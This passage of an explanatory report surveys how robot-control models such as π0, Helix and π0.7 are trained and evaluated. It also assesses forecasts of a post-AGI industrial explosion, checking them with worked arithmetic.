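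That is easy to compute when actions are tokens with 256 possible values, but harder when they are 50 sets of continuous joint positions. A simple alternative is to have the network output one chunk and penalise its squared distance from the demonstration. This fails when there are several good ways to do something. Suppose a mug stands in the way and half the demonstrators pass it on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). The output with the smallest average squared error is 0, which sends the arm into the mug.

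*Flow matching* avoids this by learning to turn random noise into a plausible action. For each training example, the computer draws random noise ε of the same size as the chunk and a number τ between 0 and 1. It then blends the noise with the demonstrated chunk:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action. The network sees the blend, the observation and the prompt, and outputs v_θ, an estimate of the direction and speed in which the blend should move as τ increases. The correct answer is A − ε, so the loss is:

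L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(A_τ, o, C) − (A − ε) ‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences over all the numbers in the chunk, and E is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of τ. (The π0 paper prints the target as ε − A, but the procedure it gives for generating actions needs the opposite sign.)

To act, the robot starts with fresh noise at τ = 0 and takes ten steps of size δ = 0.1:

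A_(τ+δ) = A_τ + δ · v_θ(A_τ, o, C)

In the mug example, the action is a single number, and a demonstration that passes on the right has A = 1. With noise ε = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, the blend is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the correct output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the network outputs 0.2, the loss is (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09, and training adjusts the weights slightly so that its next output will be higher.

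After training on both kinds of demonstration, an ideal network given a noise value of 0.5 first moves it towards the middle, because at τ = 0 either side is still possible. The value reaches about 0.35 after four steps, then turns right and arrives at 1.0 after the tenth. A run that starts from −0.5 ends at −1.0, so both runs avoid the mug.

The ten steps take little computation because the large network processes the images and instruction only once, and only the small one runs at every step. Black and colleagues pretrained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of data, mainly from seven robot configurations doing 68 broadly defined tasks. They then fine-tuned it on curated demonstrations, using 5 hours for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the hardest. It folded laundry from a crumpled heap and cleared tables, in runs of 5 to 20 minutes. On new tasks, it generally outperformed the policies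 trained from scratch.

A robot that carries out a full one-second chunk of planned movement cannot respond to what happens during that second. π0.7 therefore executes only the first 15 or 25 of the 50 actions in each chunk before it switches to a new one. Its training also simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so that each new chunk would join smoothly to the movement already under way. π0 still needed a separate set of demonstrations for each hard job.

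### Slow and fast layers

A humanoid has more joints to control than a pair of arms, and it may have to correct its grip many times before a large network has finished processing one image. Figure's *Helix*, from early 2025, divides the work between two networks. The slow one, a vision-language network with 7 billion parameters, processes the instruction and an image of the scene seven to nine times a second, and condenses what matters for the task into a single list of numbers. The fast one, with 80 million parameters, takes the latest list and new camera images, and sends 200 commands a second to the arms, fingers, head and torso. That is 22 to 29 commands for each update from the slow network, so the robot can adjust its grasp between updates.

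Figure trained the two networks together, so errors in the movements also changed what the slow network passed on. During training, it offset their inputs in time to match the gap between them on a real robot. The training data was about 500 hours of teleoperation. To label it, Figure showed clips to another vision-language network and asked what instruction would have produced the action. Helix uses ordinary regression instead of flow matching, so it is in principle subject to the averaging problem, though consistent demonstrations would make the problem less severe. Both networks run on the robot's own chips, so Helix doesn't depend on the cloud as RT-2 did.

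NVIDIA's GR00T N1, an open model for humanoids from March 2025, is divided in a similar way. Its vision-language network runs about ten times a second, and a flow-matching network turns that network's output into movements at a higher rate.

Helix did not control the robot's legs. In the version described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from early 2026, the fast network controls the whole body, and a third network beneath it keeps the robot upright. This balance layer, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, has 10 million parameters and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 environments at once, to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement.

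Balance, like backflips, suits simulation because it depends mostly on the robot's own body. The rest of the task still needed real data. Figure's main evidence was a four-minute video in which a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, with 61 actions and no human help. The robot also closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. Figure did not publish how many attempts this took, so the video shows that the robot can complete the task but not how often it succeeds.

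### Practice

All these systems imitate people, and errors are known to compound in policies trained by imitation. A policy that puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place is then in a situation a little unlike anything in its training data, which makes a second, larger mistake more likely. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) gives this as the reason it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time. This also partly explains Lee's problem of the last percent.

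The company's remedy has two parts. In the first, a person watches the robot work and takes over by teleoperation when it goes wrong. These corrections show how to recover from the policy's own mistakes, which the original demonstrations could not show.

The second part is *reinforcement learning*, in which the robot practises and learns from the results. The difficulty is identifying which action caused a failure. If a robot picks up an espresso machine's filter handle at a bad angle, the problem may not show until it tries to insert the handle. Physical Intelligence therefore trains a second network, the *value function*, to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. If it predicts 300 steps before the grasp and 450 just after, the grasp is scored as bad, even though nothing has visibly failed yet.

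The policy then trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with each action's mark as part of its input. When the robot works, the software sets that mark to "good" so that the policy produces actions of that kind. On the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour. The resulting model made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

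For each of these jobs, though, engineers had to fine-tune a separate specialist model and have it practise on real robots, with people correcting it and judging the results. The amount of practice needed is falling. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a method that improves performance on precise tasks with a few hours of data. But a household has hundreds of tasks, and someone would still have to arrange practice for each one.

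### Prompts that describe how to do the job

π0.7, which followed in April 2026, was an attempt to put the specialists' skills back into one general model. Its developers wanted to use all the data they had, including failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and the specialists' practice runs. Ordinary imitation would copy the bad along with the good, or average them.

Ai and colleagues solved this by labelling the data. During training, the prompt states how long the whole attempt took, how well it went on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. The policy thus learns what good and bad folding each look like. After training, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the training examples.

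To test this, the team sorted its shirt-folding data by quality and trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of it. Adding worse data could make the model worse without the labels, but the model kept improving when it had them. A company that can learn from poor data no longer has to throw away most of its recordings.

The prompt can also contain pictures. An instruction to open the fridge does not specify how to grip the handle, so a separate image generator produces a picture of what each camera should see once the current step is complete. The policy then finds movements that lead from the current view to the generated one. The software requests new pictures whenever the instruction changes, or after four seconds. The image generator was trained on web images and video, and its pictures pass some of that knowledge to the policy. The pictures proved critical when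 the team asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because they had only collected data of moving food the other way.

Without further training, π0.7 matched the specialists at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It typically succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks, compared with more than 90% on many familiar ones. Ai and colleagues admit they can't be certain which tasks are new, because similar movements may appear in such a large dataset under another label.

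### Language models as planners

Even a good policy may not be able to work out the next step in a long job. A general language model often can, so roboticists were using such models as planners before VLAs existed. Google's SayCan, from 2022, had a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the request, a second network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from where it stood, and the robot tried the skill with the best combined score. The planner could reason about anything covered in its training text, but the skills themselves gained nothing from that knowledge. Brohan and colleagues set out to fix this with RT-2.

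Planners are still useful with VLAs. Black and colleagues compared π0 with a smaller model that had no vision-language pretraining on clearing tables, setting them and bagging groceries. π0 did considerably better when a person gave it step-by-step commands, and improved less when a vision-language model gave them. The smaller model gained nothing overall from better commands because it did not follow them well. There were only 10 trials per task, and the two models also differed in size, but the result makes sense because a planner's usefulness is limited by how well the policy can carry out its instructions.

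Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, uses two models for this reason. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 reasons about the scene and writes the plan, and it can look up information such as local recycling rules before sorting rubbish. The other, a vision-language-action model (VLA), receives one step at a time and writes out its own short reasoning before moving the robot.

People could also use spoken instructions to teach π0.7 to plan a new task. The model had no robot demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and it failed when simply asked to do so. But a person could talk it through the job, telling it to open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato and so on. Ai and colleagues then trained a planner on these instructions, without any teleoperation, and the robot did about as well without the person. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence also reported adding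 long- and short-term memory to its models for tasks longer than ten minutes.

The planner is the part of a robot that benefits most directly from progress in digital agency, since a better general model can write better plans without new robot data. Better planning doesn't help with a grasp that the policy cannot perform.

### Learning from people without robots

Brohan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that robots might learn from videos of people the new motions that RT-2 could not learn from web data. People do housework every day, and a head-mounted camera costs much less than a robot and its operator. But videos contain no motor commands, and human hands differ from robot grippers.

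One response is to use the video only for understanding. *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes software that extracts objects, movements and distances from first-person video and turns them into questions and answers. A vision-language network is trained on these before it is trained on any robot data. This may give it a better idea of how a drawer opens, though it still has to learn from robot data how to pull one open.

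Figure made an agreement with Brookfield, an investment company that owns more than 100,000 homes, to film people going about their lives. Helix learned from this video, with no robot demonstrations, to walk through cluttered rooms in response to commands such as "go to the fridge". Navigation is probably the easiest skill to learn from video, because the movement of a head-mounted camera shows where a person walked and the robot only needs to output a direction and a speed. Brooks's objection that video leaves out touch still applies to handling objects.

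Some evidence suggests that robot data and human video work better together. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that the company's models become able to learn from human video only as their robot training grows larger and more varied. If that holds, human video would add to robot data rather than replace it.

A compromise is to have people do tasks with a handheld version of a robot's gripper. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes more than 100,000 hours of recordings made this way with cameras attached to the grippers, about ten times what π0 had less than two years earlier. Because the person holds a gripper like the robot's, each recording includes the gripper's exact path. Software labelled all the recordings in roughly two weeks by describing how the scene changed in each short segment. Xiaomi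 then used about 10,000 further hours, mostly from robots, to adapt the model to real arms and ordinary instructions.

Liang and colleagues even get training data from still photographs, using the geometry of a scene to calculate target positions for a hand following a given instruction. This data improved their model, but they note that it contains nothing about contact or forces, and that real demonstrations remain necessary.

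### World action models

Vision-language networks learn mostly from pictures and text, which teach them a lot about what objects are and less about how objects move. A network that predicts video has to learn what happens when someone tips a glass or pulls a sleeve. A *world action model* builds a policy on such a network. Given the camera image and an instruction, it predicts how the scene should change over the next moments and derives the motor commands to produce that change. π0.7's drawn pictures use a similar idea, but its image generator is added to a VLA.

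The video company Runway presented Praxis-1, a model of this kind, in autumn 2026. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026), it learns mainly from video shot from a bystander's viewpoint and needs little teleoperation. Runway's technical director, Kamil Sindi, says its performance rises with the amount of video. If so, its progress is limited by the supply of video rather than of demonstrations. Three robotics companies are trying it on their own machines after light fine-tuning. Runway has not published success rates, working speeds or comparisons with other policies, so it is too early to tell whether Sindi is right.

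Runway gives only one figure, a correlation of 0.95 between how policies perform in its simulated world and in reality. This measures the simulator, not Praxis-1's skill, and Runway has not explained how it made the comparison. If the figure is accurate, the simulator would still be useful, because companies could use it to run, without a robot, many of the thousands of attempts needed to measure reliability. The rarest failures would be the hardest to test this way, since the network would have been trained on few examples of them.

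τ0-WM, a research model from June 2026, uses prediction while the robot works. It proposes several sequences of actions, predicts the video that would follow from each, scores how far each would advance the task and revises the poor ones. Its training data came to about 27,300 hours and included teleoperation, handheld grippers and human video, so it did not escape the need for robot data. Generating video also takes time. Liang and colleagues left it out of CogACT2 because they wanted to find out how far a simple design could go. Le Fil Robotique describes Figure, Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA, whose GR00T series had reached version N2 by mid-2026, as relying more on robot data than Runway does.

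### Whether more data keeps helping

The comparison with language depends on steady improvement as data grows. Xiaomi tested this by training a model with 5 billion parameters on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of a 20,000-hour set of recordings. The more data the model had, the more accurately it predicted movements in unseen recordings. With a quarter or less, it began to memorise its examples and got worse as training went on. Enlarging the model from about 2 billion to 10 billion parameters helped less than adding data. Models that predicted better also did better on real robots in unfamiliar rooms.

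Variety seems to matter as well as quantity. Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and separately without a random 20%. The model that lost the varied data did much worse on short new tasks, although both models were trained on the same amount of data. This supports the companies' case fairly well. It also implies that a second thousand hours of towel folding would help much less than the first.

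Neither experiment shows how much data would be enough. After fine-tuning with an average of less than 10 hours of data per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time across four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's older π0.5. That is a large improvement for so little data, but a robot that fails one time in four is not ready to work alone. Nobody has published a trend that reliably predicts how many hours of data would raise the success rate from 75% to 99%.

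Another measure of progress is how much work customers have to do. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, much as language-model companies do (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Developers upload data, fine-tune a model on Physical Intelligence's computers and run it on their own robots over the internet, though some had trouble with their connections. Early users have robots cooking, packing boxes and loading trucks. The company found that the process of improving a robot was much the same across these jobs: collect demonstrations, train the model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to collect next. One start-up, Almond, needed four days of this to get its robot to smooth the edges of a metal spacer. That is quick compared with programming a robot by hand, but it still takes days of skilled people's time for one task, whereas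 a language model would usually need only a written request.

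## The case that robots will follow quickly once AI can do all cognitive work

Almond's four days of work on one metal part required skilled labor, which would become cheap if an AI system could do the same jobs. Some researchers therefore expect general AI to end the lag, even if robots are improving slowly now. Binder, who denies that hardware is the bottleneck, makes the most detailed case. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also control machines, and he calculates that an economy staffed by such machines could double its physical output about once a year. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate a similar speed in *The Industrial Explosion*, but expect robots to come some time after AI has taken over cognitive work.

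### From remote work to robot control

Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Some remote work, such as mechanical engineering and animation, requires spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. In Part 5 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series from 2026, Binder adds that people already drive cars, perform surgery and steer robots from a distance, and that AGI could do the same with suitable motors and grippers. He concedes that someone could define AGI to exclude operating machines, and that such a system is logically possible, but he doubts AI will develop that way.

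If steering a robot counts as a remote job, Binder's premise is true by definition, because AI cannot do every remote job until it can steer a robot as well as a person can. But this definition also sets a later date for AGI. The lag between digital and physical competence starts when AI reaches human level on a broad range of digital work, which could happen years before it masters teleoperation. Under this definition, the premise rules out a long wait after AGI but leaves open how long AI might be good at almost everything else before then.

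If "remote jobs" means only desk jobs, the premise becomes a doubtful empirical claim. An animator can spend a day on a few seconds of movement and correct whatever looks wrong, but a robot hand has a fraction of a second to react when a mug starts to slip, and it can't undo a breakage. METR found that AI was about two years behind even at operating a computer by looking at the screen.

The essay *Robot-Use Agents*, published on an MIT website, lists researchers' reasons for doubting that language models could run robots: the models responded too slowly, reasoned poorly about space and understood too little about physical causes. According to the essay, these limitations are "starting to melt away" with Fable and Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and every robot with an internet connection could become a tool for them. Its evidence is recent demonstrations, which can't show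 how often a model succeeds. Still, slow responses matter less than they seem to, because a large model can leave quick corrections to a small, fast policy, as Figure's Helix does.

AGI could also help without controlling any robot, by doing robotics engineers' work, such as writing training code, building simulators, studying failures and deciding what data to collect next. Binder says in Part 1 of the series that robots' lack of dexterity and intelligence would be "straightforwardly solvable" with advanced AI. This argument is probably the better one, since it doesn't depend on the definition of a remote job. But Binder doesn't estimate how long that would take. Even a million AI engineers would have to wait for robots to try tasks in real kitchens, at least where simulators reproduce physical contact badly.

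The roboticist Eric Jang went further in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024), arguing that robotics and language models pose the same engineering and infrastructure problems, so general AI with and without a body should arrive at roughly the same time. He thought the hardware was ready and the necessary ideas were already published. Software agents have since pulled far ahead of robots, which suggests that the problems were less alike than he thought. His forecast could still come true, since nobody has built either kind of general AI.

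Having people steer robots remotely partly tests Binder's premise, because people are already general intelligences. If today's robots lacked only a competent controller, companies could hire people in low-wage countries to steer them through all kinds of manual work, but few do. A headset and a slow connection may handicap a human operator, while an AI controller could read every sensor directly. Binder answers that nobody had much reason to build general-purpose machinery while each machine needed a person to run it. That is plausible, but it means someone would have to design and build much of this machinery after the AI arrived.

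### When a robot would pay for itself

Binder expects investors to pay for the machinery because the returns would be enormous. He estimates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks. That requires 1,000 hours of work at $30 an hour, which is possible only if the robot works all 168 hours of the week at human speed. The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases.

| Price of robot | Speed compared with a person | Hours worked per week | Weeks to pay back |
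| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 | Equal | 168 | 6 |
| $30,000 | Equal | 40 | 25 |
| $30,000 | One quarter | 168 | 24 |
| $30,000 | One tenth | 168 | 60 |
| $200,000 | Equal | 168 | 40 |

Binder bases the price on car manufacturing, which uses similar metals, motors, batteries and electronics. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. In Part 1, however, Binder says humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

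The calculation leaves out the robot's repairs, supervision and control computers, as well as the benefits, breaks and management that make a worker cost more than the hourly wage. Even in the table's slowest case, the robot pays for itself in little over a year. The price is therefore less important than whether the robot can work without constant supervision, since paying a $30-an-hour supervisor for each robot would eliminate the saving. The six-week payback would apply only to early buyers, because wages for the same work would fall as robots became more common.

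### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Binder estimates growth for a whole economy using input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables show the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. The latest full set covers 2017.

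The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it produces. An invented economy with a single industry shows how this works. Suppose that for each unit of yearly output, the industry uses up 0.4 units as inputs and needs 0.8 units of capital, and that 5% of the capital wears out each year. Replacing worn-out capital takes 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 units. That leaves 1 − 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.56 units for new capital, so the growth rate is:

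g = 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.70

The economy grows by 70% a year, compounding continuously, and doubles in ln 2 / 0.70 = 0.99 years.

With many industries, each number becomes a table:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. A is what each industry buys from every other per dollar of its output, K is the capital it needs, and D is the capital it must replace each year. The solution is the mix of industries that can all grow together at the rate g. In Binder's results, machinery rises from 1.1% of output in today's economy to 17.1% in that mix, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%.

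Real economies grow much more slowly than this. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces things that have worn out. Binder argues that they have little reason to build many more factories, because there would be nobody to staff them. If factories could also make the workers, that limit would disappear.

To represent automation, Binder replaces each industry's wage bill with robots and computing, and keeps everything else as it was in 2017. Using tables for 402 industries, he finds that output could double roughly every year. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. The technical series, which uses 398 industries, shows how the doubling time changes as he adds costs and delays:

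| Included in the calculation | Doubling time with today's operating hours (years) | Doubling time with plants staffed around the clock (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus doubled costs for mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption of nearly half of net output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

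Binder's claim that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without slowing growth significantly does not match his tables, which he revised in May. With today's operating hours, that increase raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. Growth would still be very fast, but Lee's worries about expensive robots deserve more weight than Binder gives them. The true cost could also be more than ten times higher, because Binder's central figure for the computing needed to match a person comes from a range that spans four orders of magnitude.

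Construction delays slow growth because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. In the one-industry example, suppose new capital starts work T years after the economy makes it. It then comes from the smaller output of T years ago, and the growth rate has to satisfy:

g × e^(gT) = 0.70

With a delay of one year, g falls to about 0.45 and doubling takes about a year and a half. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Six months is the average delay for a factory that takes a year to build, because materials arrive throughout construction, some of them just before it opens. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

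Binder says that if half of output were reinvested and people consumed the rest, the economy and the supply of goods to people would both double every 20 months. That appears to be twice the doubling time of about ten months that he gets before adding delays. With delays and more expensive mining, his table gives a doubling time of a little over two years.

These rates apply only once the economy consists largely of the industries that growth needs. Part 2 starts from the present US economy, which makes too few machine tools to expand at full speed. In Binder's model, energy production takes about four years to double and about two more to double again, while the number of robots rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* gives growth of about 14% a year for China's electricity production from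 2004 to 2007, a rate that would double it in just over five years. The first doubling in the model is therefore only slightly faster than China's pace, but the later ones have no precedent.

Binder considers his estimate conservative because he keeps production methods designed around people. In Part 3 he removes offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, and lets industries return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. Doubling then takes four to eight months. Energy limits would slow this growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown about fourfold, and in Part 4 he identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Running everything on electricity, with solar panels at today's costs, would lengthen the doubling time to almost a year and a half, even without the offices and cabs.

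### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar call this kind of growth an industrial explosion, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start later and go more slowly than an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. The computation per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, but they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. Robots also take longer to build more robots than software takes to improve software. Their account includes a lag from the start, unlike Binder's premise.

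Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages: human manual workers directed by AI, autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. For the first stage, they estimate that the best manual workers are two to six times as productive as average ones, and that expert guidance from AI could bring most workers close to the best. They add gains from better-run firms and from office workers moving into manual jobs once AI has taken over cognitive work, which might double the manual workforce. Altogether, they think physical output could reach about ten times today's level "within a few years".

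The tenfold figure is much shakier than the yearly doubling. Readers who commented on the essay pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce could not quickly double. Without those extra workers, the estimate would fall to about fivefold. Some of the difference between workers must also come from strength, stamina and equipment, which instructions can't supply. A bricklayer who works three times as fast also needs three times as many bricks. Even doubling output would matter, though, because it would require no progress in robotics.

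In the robot-factory stage, machines replace manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of this stage by robot doubling time, the time an automated economy needs to double its stock of robots and other physical machines. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the doubling time would be on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade, with today's physical technology and unlimited AI engineers and managers.

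Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, as their figure for the whole economy would suggest, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. There would then be 512 times as many robots. This assumes that supplies of energy and materials keep up and that costs keep falling at the same pace.

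Nanotechnology, the last stage, would use very small machines that copy themselves much faster. The evidence for this is mostly biological. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. Animals show that fast self-copying is possible, but not that machines able to build something like a chip factory could copy themselves as quickly.

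Binder's yearly figure agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two estimates are not fully independent, since Davidson commented on Binder's work and both rest on how fast physical capital can reproduce. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) works from factories and parts, and assumes that human engineers remain in charge. It examines how much wars and other shocks sped up the production of tanks, aircraft and drones. A similar boost would give doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robot, such as factory arms.

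Denain and Rivière also looked for shortages. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement at a joint. The world's present output of reducers would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. This supports a doubling time of about a year, provided somebody first develops a robot worth buying in such numbers.

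### Objections and replies

Binder thinks that if one task in 20 resisted automation, people would probably have automated it too by the time output had grown 20-fold and labour ran short. That growth is a little over four doublings, which in Part 2 would take six years or more from the start of full automation, so there would be some time to solve the last problems. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, also argues that critics often mention bottlenecks without estimating how much growth they would allow.

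Computer chips are a more specific possible bottleneck. A reader of Part 1 suggested that advanced chip factories might be too complex to double every year at any level of spending. Binder answered that chips would make up only a small share of the capital, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip factories. The reader doubted that this would work in such a complicated industry. Binder admitted that he had not investigated the question in detail, and that one of his broad industry categories could hide a chip shortage. The tables also treat knowledge as free, including the tacit knowledge that Lee thinks would take so long to recover.

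Others ask who would buy all this output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, which is enough demand for the first three or four doublings. Beyond that, his argument relies largely on competition between countries and companies to keep investment high.

Binder argues that slow adoption matters little, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a few years of delay afterwards are "a rounding error". That is reasonable for estimating the date of the industrial explosion, but not for estimating the length of the lag, which consists of those years of delay. He also points out that people adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. But they already owned the devices it ran on, whereas robots need factories that nobody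 has built yet.

Binder accepts that regulation would slow robots down but doubts that it could stop them. If one US state banned them, companies would build next door, and if the United States gave them up, China could gain a vastly larger industrial base. *Explosive growth from AI automation* similarly concludes that holding back growth would generally require lasting global coordination. This is a good argument against expecting a permanent halt, but ordinary permits and safety rules can cause delay without such coordination, and Binder's fastest construction schedules, in Part 3, leave out all regulatory time. By his Part 1 figures, an economy with plants running around the clock could double in about a year and a half once it was fully under way, even if buildings took four years to complete. The first doubling would take longer, up to seven years in Part 2 with a one-year average delay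 and 30% of output saved.

The most basic objection is that all of this relies on an AI that does not exist. Binder himself says that current systems are not close to AGI and that he has failed to automate his own job. He replies that people who forecast slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology rather than economics. Not everyone who expects very powerful AI accepts this. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts an intelligence explosion but growth orders of magnitude below the explosive forecasts.

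Vasco Grilo made a narrower version of the objection when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. He wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because Binder's growth rates apply only once AI can control a robot hand as well as a person can, and the input-output tables contain no information about when that will happen.

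## Whether robot skills carry over to new homes, objects and machines

Tests in unfamiliar surroundings provide some of the best evidence on when AI will control robots well. A policy trained in one kitchen may fail in the next because the counters are higher or the drawers have different handles. If robots needed new data for every home, a company would have to send a crew to each customer to collect it, and household robots would spread slowly even if they worked well in the laboratory. People who trust scaling expect broad pretraining to remove most of the need for new data, while sceptics expect that need to persist.

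So far, robot skills carry over fairly well to new homes and objects, and sometimes to a different robot body, but robots usually need help with new tasks.

### Figure's trial in 30 rented homes

Figure reported on 17 September 2026 that its Figure 03 humanoid succeeded in 56% of 420 trials. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". Before each trial, staff scattered toys over the floor and furniture, dropped towels in a crumpled pile or messed up a bed. In *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR gives the counts from Figure's own report.

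| Chore | What counted as success | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
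| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last figure as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

The scoring was strict. A robot that put away 14 toys and left one on the sofa got nothing, as did one that folded a towel but did not put it in the basket. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended as a failure. The time limits were more generous, at one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi reported in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) that the robot in one of Figure's videos took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

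All-or-nothing scoring makes long chores look harder than they are. If the robot puts away each toy with probability p, independently of the others, it clears a room of 14 toys with probability p¹⁴. A 40% success rate therefore implies that p is about 0.94. The same calculation gives about 0.89 for each towel, so towels are harder than toys, as one would expect of cloth, even though the robot finished the towel chore more often.

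"Zero-shot" here refers to new homes and objects, not new chores. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes, and the sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes. It set aside the toys, towels and bedding in advance, and an AI model and then a person checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. But Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores with data from other places. It fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each chore and used that version unchanged in every home.

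The chores may also have appeared in Index, the collection of videos of everyday human activity used for pretraining. None of the three made up more than 1.90% of it, according to the Chinese site ifanr in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). But Index is very large, and at the rate Figure says it gathers video, 1.9% of a single day's uploads would be nearly 1,000 hours.

Figure used the same model design, chore data and test conditions for both columns of the table, and says the tests were blind. This is good evidence that pretraining caused the improvement. However, the policy in the right-hand column started from random weights, with no pretraining of any kind, while most current robot models start from a network that already understands images and text. Xiaomi made the fairer comparison with its own model. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that a version built on an ordinary vision-language network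 succeeded 26% of the time on four chores in unfamiliar places, and 75% after pretraining on 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. The gain from learning about movement is still large, but about threefold rather than the sevenfold in Figure's test.

The 420 trials tell us less than 420 trials in separate homes would. Figure ran about 14 in each home, and a cramped bedroom or a slippery table affects several of them at once. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by a design effect:

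design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per home and ρ is how strongly results within the same home are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ were 0, the 95% interval around 56% would run from about 52% to 61%. With a ρ of 0.2, which is only a guess, the design effect is 3.6, the trials give as much information as about 117 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 47% and 65%. In the worst case, a ρ of 1, the interval runs from 39% to 74%, and even its low end is far above any plausible result for the policy without pretraining.

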